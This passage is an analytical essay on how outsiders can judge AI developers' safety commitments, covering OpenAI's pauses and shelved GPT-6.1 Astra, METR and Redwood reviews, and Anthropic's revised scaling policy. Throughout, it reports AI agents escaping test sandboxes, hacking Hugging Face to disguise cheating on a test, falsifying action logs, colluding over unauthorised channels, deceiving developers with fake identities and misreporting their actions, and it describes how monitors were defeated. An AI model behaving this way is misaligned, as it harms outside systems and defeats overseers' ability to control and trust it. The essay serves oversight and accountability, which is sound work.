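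OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figures. The two-week pause was a sunk cost. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a release to earn back what they spent on a model, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasted 16 weeks, launching two weeks late would lose an eighth of it. OpenAI may have lost less, because a pause in training doesn't necessarily delay the launch by the same amount.

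Monitoring is an instalment cost, and a fairly heavy one, although the 20% applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, not to all its computing power. The more secure research systems are partly a reducible cost, because now that OpenAI has built them, keeping its promise to isolate dangerous models costs less.

An indifferent developer would also have taken some of these steps, because another attack like the one on Hugging Face could have damaged OpenAI's own systems or led to lawsuits. The isolation and much of the monitoring are therefore weak evidence of commitment. The hold on the largest training run is somewhat stronger evidence, because OpenAI was waiting for evidence that its models would behave as intended, not just for better security. Still, even an indifferent developer has some reason to avoid training a model it can't control.

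Political pressure is another possible motive, but Senator Bernie Sanders's letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cannot explain OpenAI's first steps. Sanders wrote on 10 August, threatening Senate action if the companies did not act themselves, and TechSpot wondered how much the letter had influenced OpenAI. Other lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI had announced the slower release three days before the letter, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had already spoken about slower testing at a security conference that week. At most, the letter encouraged OpenAI to do more or to publicise what it was already doing.

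OpenAI was also preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public. This could have encouraged or discouraged a corrective step, since investors might want reassurance after a hacking scandal but might also dislike delays.

The need to keep staff is a more convincing selfish motive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. He also argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, even a developer indifferent to safety might have paused. This motive could still produce good conduct for as long as the company needs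 those researchers.

Toner also thought the pause was a good sign and a possible guide for the future. On X, she argued that pacing development meant developers taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. Her approval carries some weight because she had helped remove Altman.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is how it handled uncertainty. It acted because it could not show that Astra was safe, whereas in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex it had relied on a lack of evidence that the model was dangerous in the relevant way. Its framework already committed it to pause development at the Critical level, as Fortune notes, but OpenAI decided whether Astra had reached that level. An indifferent developer could have called the tests inconclusive and carried on, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong about a model they couldn't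 use.

OpenAI could undo most of the slowdown whenever it liked. TechSpot points out that the company never said when the slowdown began or when it would return to its normal pace. It also did not publish a test that its models had to pass before the largest run could go ahead. Outsiders would probably not notice if it cut back its monitoring a year later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also planning to rewrite the framework that had called for the pause. It was doubtful, too, that a short pause could fix the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, as saying that researchers had found it to be "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought.

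Later events support both sides. At the end of September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. A second pause makes the first look less like a one-off gesture. But OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, so it had an obvious reason to want to be seen acting.

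By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI may have been sincere about the pause and still not fixed the problem.

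### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but according to Axios they had not technically escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access.

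A pause is only one way to reduce a risk, and a developer whose safeguards already work has little reason to stop, so the other developer's decision not to pause doesn't establish that OpenAI was now the more committed of the two. How much we can learn from that decision depends on what a committed developer would have done in the same position.

Suppose there are 100 committed developers and 100 indifferent ones that want good publicity. If the safeguards are good, perhaps 30 of the committed developers and 20 of the indifferent ones would pause. Of the 150 that carry on, 70 are committed, so carrying on lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that a developer is committed only from 50% to 47%. If the safeguards are clearly failing, perhaps 90 of the committed developers would pause but still only 20 of the indifferent ones, and carrying on would lower the estimate to 11%. The numbers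 are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders should look at the safeguards before drawing any conclusion from the lack of a pause.

The evidence on Anthropic's safeguards was mixed. The AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how often the models misbehave would require the number of tests each one took, but these counts are a reason to examine Anthropic's confidence closely.

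Anthropic had also made other sacrifices. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Axios reports that Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development the same month. That call is consistent with refusing to pause alone, because a company that stops by itself loses customers to its rivals, whereas a joint pause affects everyone. But calling for a global pause requires little sacrifice while one is unlikely, so an indifferent developer could do the same.

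Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards isn't evidence of commitment either. Anthropic stood to gain customers while OpenAI slowed down, and an indifferent developer would also have said its safeguards were good enough.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Safety head Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

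The timing made the decision a bigger sacrifice. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit". He expects people to accuse the company of using safety fears to hype its products, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to such fears. That makes publicity a less likely motive.

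A selfish developer might still have shelved this model. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and they won't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. By that standard, OpenAI did the minimum. Releasing the model would have been especially risky for OpenAI's reputation, because the company had paused training over its agents' behaviour only days earlier.

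The decision seems better evidence than the security work in August, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over its own test results. No outsider had the model or could have run those tests. An indifferent developer might have relaxed its standard slightly or decided that warning users was enough. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

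OpenAI also constrained itself a little by explaining why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If it later released a model with the same two faults, critics could quote that explanation. But the penalty would be mostly embarrassment, and OpenAI would still choose the tests and the passing score.

Part of the shelving was easy to reverse because OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model. It gave up one version and some weeks of sales, but not its whole investment, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A short delay is not a bad sign in itself, because a committed developer would also want to repair the model and sell it. The important question is whether the repair worked. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. Good scores on those two evaluations would therefore be weaker evidence than good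 behaviour in situations OpenAI had not used for training.

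## Repairs that outsiders can check

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, customers could not compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved, so they had to take the company's word that the faults were gone. A checkable repair, by contrast, is a corrective step that a developer specifies clearly enough for outsiders to find out whether the developer took it and whether it worked.

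### Five questions to ask about a repair

- *Is it specific?* Almost any later conduct would fit "we will strengthen our monitoring". A promise to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful.
- *Is it dated?* Without a deadline, a developer that has done nothing can always say that it is still working on it.
- *Does it leave a trace outside the company?* The trace might be a published report, a change in a product or a letter that someone else keeps.
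- *Has someone independent examined it?* This means someone who has seen the repair itself, not just a description of it, and who does not lose anything by reporting that it failed.
- *Would failure become known?* If the developer quietly stopped after six months, somebody would have to notice and be free to tell the public.

A repair can be good without meeting every criterion. When OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements, each person could check the release without an auditor by comparing a letter with the contract. Security work is harder to check. A developer can describe it precisely and finish it on time without producing anything an outsider can see.

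The evidence that a developer offers for a repair also varies in strength. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | Words that critics can quote if they prove false | The company chooses all of them |
| A published document | Details that staff, victims and rivals can contradict | The company decides what to leave out |
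| A review by a party the company chose | Somebody else has looked inside | The company may set the questions and edit the answers |
| A review with free access and the right to publish | The reviewer can follow the evidence and report bad news | It covers one period only |
| Continuing inspection | Somebody would notice if the repair lapsed | It is expensive, and inspectors can grow close to the company |

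The order is rough, because a detailed document that the injured party can check against its own records may be worth more than a review of one narrow question. Approval by a developer's own safety committee belongs in the first row, no matter how senior its members are, unless they can publish their disagreements.

### How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, but did not connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July.

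In its first notice, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible, shared preliminary findings and listed its immediate steps. The title described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners, and the notice ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

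OpenAI soon came under pressure to give details. At a press event on 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report without saying when, and later said it would come in "the coming weeks". On 25 July, Delangue made public what he had asked of OpenAI, which was to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

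On 29 July, OpenAI said the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. It also said METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were assessing the models' behaviour and would publish their terms, scope and findings. OpenAI promised no separate report from CrowdStrike, so readers have only OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

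Both reports appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR and Redwood's was 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents (models working on their own) were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led duty staff to the cybersecurity test, but they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found a more serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

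These admissions are the best evidence of candour in the correction, because they embarrassed OpenAI and outsiders could hardly have discovered the facts alone. They also change how to read the first notice, in which OpenAI wrote in July that its security team discovered the activity internally. That was true, but the team's alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

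OpenAI was less consistent about how much it blamed itself. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" led to a quicker response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a fault.

The report also had gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents and did not reply when asked about them. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, was a little shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was nearly all text.

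### What METR and Redwood could see

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

The review was originally planned for two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, which had been chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages between agents at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents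 behind well over 95% of the traffic. This check matters a lot because a company that controls the files can otherwise shape a review by choosing which ones to hand over.

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they were never meant to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

The limits were considerable, and METR states them openly:

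- OpenAI set the dates. The investigation left out the earlier warnings in May and most of the later activity against OpenAI's own systems.
- The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.
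- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators stated that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.
- They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

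The last limit matters most here. METR and Redwood offered no support for the repairs, but readers could easily think they did, because the independent report was published on the same day as the list of repairs.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes them as looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. OpenAI's blog post mentions both motives. The difference matters in practice because guarding the answers better would stop a model from looking them up but would do little to stop it from deceiving its examiner.

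OpenAI also wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR and Redwood found false records of the agents' actions in about 7% of their transcripts, though every case was a small test. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI meant different records or a different kind of tampering. It would be useful to know which, because OpenAI's main repair is closer monitoring.

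Agreement between the reports is only partly independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on METR and Redwood's work for its own report and commented on their drafts. Hugging Face's records are a better cross-check. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts support that date.

### Which of OpenAI's repairs can anyone check?

OpenAI's two August documents contain dozens of corrective steps. The table applies the five questions to the main ones, along with two promises from July.

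| Promised step | Specific | Dated | Outside trace | Independently examined | Failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical report | Yes | Loosely | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Let METR and Redwood publish findings | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Lock away the model mainly responsible | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only through a leak |
| Monitor the reasoning of capable models in training and tests | Yes | In force by August | No | In part, in October | Only if reviewers return |
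| Pause work when staff cannot quickly dismiss a severe alert | Yes | In force by August | No | Not publicly | No |
| Isolate research systems from the internet | Partly | No | No | Not publicly | Only after another escape |
| Train models to stop when a task is impossible | Partly | No | Yes, in released models | In part | Partly |
| Write clearer rules for escalating concerns | No | No | No | No | No |

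Anyone can confirm that OpenAI kept both of its promises about publication. Most of the steps that would prevent another break-in are much harder to check.

OpenAI's effort to lock away the model shows that a company can wrongly believe its repair is complete. OpenAI had recorded all work with that family of models as shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. The public learned this only because OpenAI chose to mention it a month later.

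The rule about severe alerts is the most precise. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses a real weakness, because the duty staff in June received an alert and let the test continue. But outsiders cannot see whether staff follow the rule. OpenAI could change that if every few months it published how many severe alerts it had, how many led to a pause and how long staff took. These figures would be of little use to a rival.

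OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had improved its monitors for the investigation to better detect the behaviour seen in this incident, so they ought to catch it. A fairer test would use misconduct that the monitors' designers had not seen.

One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". Outsiders have therefore confirmed that the system exists and that it has vulnerabilities. Some were to be expected, since the purpose of the exercise was to find them. A second test of whether OpenAI had fixed them would reveal more about its commitment.

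The evidence on the models' behaviour is less encouraging. GPT-6 Astra came out after the August promises and still behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in the AI Security Institute's simulations, so any changes OpenAI had made to its training by then were not enough. Better isolation may not make up for this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that stronger security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so OpenAI could complete the security half of its plan and still have another escape.

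### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly given METR access to material behind its risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the dangers from its models are acceptable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. For a March 2026 review, it shared an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could sabotage its users. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of that report and explained how they differed.

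Anthropic's February report covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research, which could make models advance faster than anyone can make them safe. In the next review, in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR criticised its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

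Anthropic then let METR look more closely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

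In August, by contrast, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

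The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a firm "not yet" when the company's private estimate was close to the threshold and the company had real doubt about which side it was on. Brinsa reports that METR suggested calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative than calling it below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read both versions of Anthropic's report could have noticed the difference in wording.

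### What a redacted review can tell readers

In November Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This reason is believable, because rivals would want evidence of how a company speeds up its research, but readers cannot tell whether it explains every deletion.

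Redaction prevents readers from following the argument from the data to the conclusion, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who saw the data. This is a greater loss when the data are ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different figure from the same material.

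The terms of the review give readers some protection. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without those rights, readers could not tell whether a reviewer had nothing more to say or the company had stopped it from saying more.

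Criticism in a redacted review deserves more weight than approval. Suppose that 100 repairs work and 100 do not, and that a reviewer who depends on the company approves 90 of the good repairs and 60 of the bad ones. A repair that this reviewer approves has only a 60% chance of working, but 40 of the 50 rejected repairs, or 80%, are bad. A more independent reviewer might approve the same 90 good repairs and only 20 bad ones. An approved repair would then have an 82% chance of working, and a rejected one an 89% chance of being bad. In this example, dependence makes approval less reliable by 22 percentage points and rejection by only 9. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever pressure from the company pushes reviewers towards approval.

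On this reasoning, METR's complaint about Anthropic's wording is stronger evidence than its agreement that the risk was low. The finding about speed is harder to classify. It was awkward for Anthropic, which had reported a lower figure, but it may also have impressed customers and investors, so Anthropic did not necessarily want METR's figure to be lower.

### Can reviewers be independent, and is their standard worth passing?

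AP (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group", but METR wrote in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR also receives access to models, and free use of them, from companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

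This is a serious problem. Few reviewers would disclose it, so the footnote makes it easier to judge. Despite this pressure, METR published an unfavourable review of Anthropic in May, and Anthropic gave it 11 weeks of access a few months later. OpenAI likewise opened its monitoring to METR and Redwood after their August report. An indifferent developer would be less inclined to keep inviting its critics back. But outsiders cannot see which criticisms a reviewer softened or which questions it chose not to raise, so the dependence still counts against every favourable verdict.

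The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR and Redwood could neither run the main model at OpenAI nor analyse its training data.

Developers can reasonably say that security limits what they disclose. A full description of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get around it, possibly including the models. But a reviewer can study the secret details and publish only the result, and a developer can publish dates, counts and outcomes without explaining its defences. Security also doesn't explain some of OpenAI's omissions. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, yet it released more technical evidence than OpenAI did. The instructions OpenAI gave its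 agents would probably not help an attacker much, especially as the test's creators supply standard templates for such instructions.

Even an independent and honest reviewer can certify something worthless if the standard is too low. An auditor checking xAI's models against the company's limit on lying would have passed a model that lied in 49% of cases. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that OpenAI's monitoring covers every training run it is supposed to cover without checking whether it catches anything.

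Readers can guard against this by looking at a review's scope before its verdict and asking what result would have counted as a failure. The October exercise at OpenAI does well on this test. The reviewers tried to defeat the installed safeguards, rather than just checking them off a list, and they succeeded. It is harder to pass this kind of review with an empty repair, although a developer intent on deception could still prepare for a visit it knew was coming. Unannounced visits or permanent on-site inspectors would make that more difficult, but a developer that invites its reviewers can also stop inviting them.

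## Weakening a commitment openly instead of breaking it

A reviewer can only compare a developer's conduct with the rules in force at the time, and the developer usually writes those rules. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can announce a weaker one first, and then do what the old one ruled out without being in breach. But developers also have honest reasons to revise commitments they wrote when they knew much less about the technology, so a revision is not a bad sign in itself.

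### Why a sensible promise becomes hard to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it makes sense to adopt now but will not make sense to carry out later, even if everything happens as expected.

Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The developer gains $300 million from the promise, mostly because it attracts staff who would otherwise work elsewhere. It estimates a 20% chance that it will have to pause, which would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, so the promise is worth making even if the developer fully intends to keep it. Then a model reaches that level. The developer has already received the $300 million benefit, and the pause now costs the full $1 billion.

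What happens next depends on how cheaply the developer can get out. If breaking the promise would cost $600 million in lost trust, but announcing a weaker promise would cost only $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will announce a weaker promise. Such a developer keeps its word only when

*K* < *B* and *K* < *R*,

where *K* is the cost of keeping the promise, *B* the cost of breaking it and *R* the cost of revising it. A penalty for breaking a promise raises *B*, but it does little good if *R* stays low. Outsiders who understand this should give the developer much less credit for the promise in the first place.

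People often illustrate the problem with Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed. This worked because he could not untie himself, but a developer that can rewrite its own safety framework can release itself from its commitments.

A developer that discovers that a promised safeguard doesn't work has a new reason to revise its promise. If it weakens a promise to pause only because pausing would be as expensive as everyone expected, it has learned nothing new, and the change is time inconsistency.

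### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its notes on the October 2024 version, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

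Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic kept some conditions under which it would delay a model. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The table shows what the new policy requires if Anthropic has such a model but cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause in all three situations.

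| Situation | What version 3.0 requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make the argument | Delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
| The race is close and at least one competitor cannot make the argument | No delay |

The last situation is probably the most likely, because the other two apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it will rarely have. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others are doing the same, it must publish a report that explains its reasoning and describes what it did to warn the public. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

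The old promise was also conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, published a long defence of it the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that in earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR had suggested such an escape clause in 2023, with Karnofsky's help. Under METR's version, a developer could carry on only after trying everything else, and it had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

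Anthropic dropped the promise without any such admission. Karnofsky says this is because the evidence may stay in a "grey zone" for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with certain weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in that position cannot honestly announce an emergency. However, the old promise required adequate safeguards before training went ahead, even without proof of danger, so it was designed for this sort of uncertainty.

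Many people had understood the promise as firm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples anyone had given. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

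### Would a lone pause hand the lead to others?

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

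Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm governments into acting, and expects it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors recruit and raise money. In his view, a company that is winning is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He thinks a lone pause might be right one day, but that nobody can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

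Most of this, even if true, was foreseeable. METR asked in a 2023 article what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky discussed the same danger in his Carnegie paper on if-then commitments. He readily admits that the poor prospects for regulation were already known by February 2026. In his view, these policies were always meant to prepare for regulation and push companies to improve their safeguards, not to bring about a voluntary pause. This matches his earlier writing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made a promise that sounded unconditional.

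A related objection is that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Pausing is easy when no competitor is close, so outsiders can learn little about how a developer will behave under pressure from a promise that holds only then. Critics on LessWrong argued that Anthropic had never really committed to anything if it could change the policy whenever it liked. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could not do so, since he had pushed for the change for a year before it happened. That delay shows real resistance inside the company, but outsiders could not see it or count on it.

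The summer of 2026 partly tested whether AI developers would stop work without a formal agreement that their competitors would do the same, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, while Anthropic said that it would not need to. At the start of September, however, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

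But these pauses were short, covered only part of each company's work and followed embarrassing incidents. They suggest that a developer can survive a brief pause, but they reveal little about the kind that worried Karnofsky, which might last for years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's old promise was at least an attempt at predictability, since the company said in advance when it would stop.

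In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the February change. Anthropic has since argued for a joint solution instead, saying in its September statement that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". This fits its reasoning in February but leaves open what Anthropic would do if no such mechanism appeared.

### Did the old rule distort safety assessments?

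Karnofsky's second argument relies on what he saw inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, a model would cross one of two of the highest thresholds if it could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic would then have had to protect the model from theft by hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security it had defined.

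Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable decision because of it.

Karnofsky's most believable argument is the one where he admits that Anthropic staff were under pressure to reach convenient conclusions, because this is embarrassing for his employer. One commenter noted that he stands to become very rich through his wife when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That is a good reason to be careful with his judgement that the new policy is better, but it gives him no motive to reveal the pressure on staff.

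The argument also supports a different solution from Anthropic's. A company that has trouble judging its own models honestly because a bad result carries a heavy penalty could keep the penalty and let someone else judge the models. Anthropic instead removed most of the penalty and continued to judge its models itself. It did promise outside review, but only for reports that cover highly capable models and leave out important information. Karnofsky says the company wanted to start outside review sooner but was not ready to commit to it, because few organisations had the expertise and no conflict of interest.

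The old promise to pause was probably not the only source of pressure. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold would no longer have forced Anthropic to pause, yet it still preferred the reassuring wording. It published the February report whose conclusion METR found inadequately supported, and the August statement that sounded firmer than its private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. These are only two cases, and honest researchers can disagree about evidence this ambiguous.

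The timing also makes the second argument look more like a case of time inconsistency. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky writes that when he first promoted such policies, he already doubted that anyone could make models safe from governments that quickly, but he hoped that companies would "figure something out". He later learned how much an unachievable target distorted everyday work. That was a real discovery, but a smaller one than learning that the target was unachievable would have been.

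### Can published plans replace a promise to pause?

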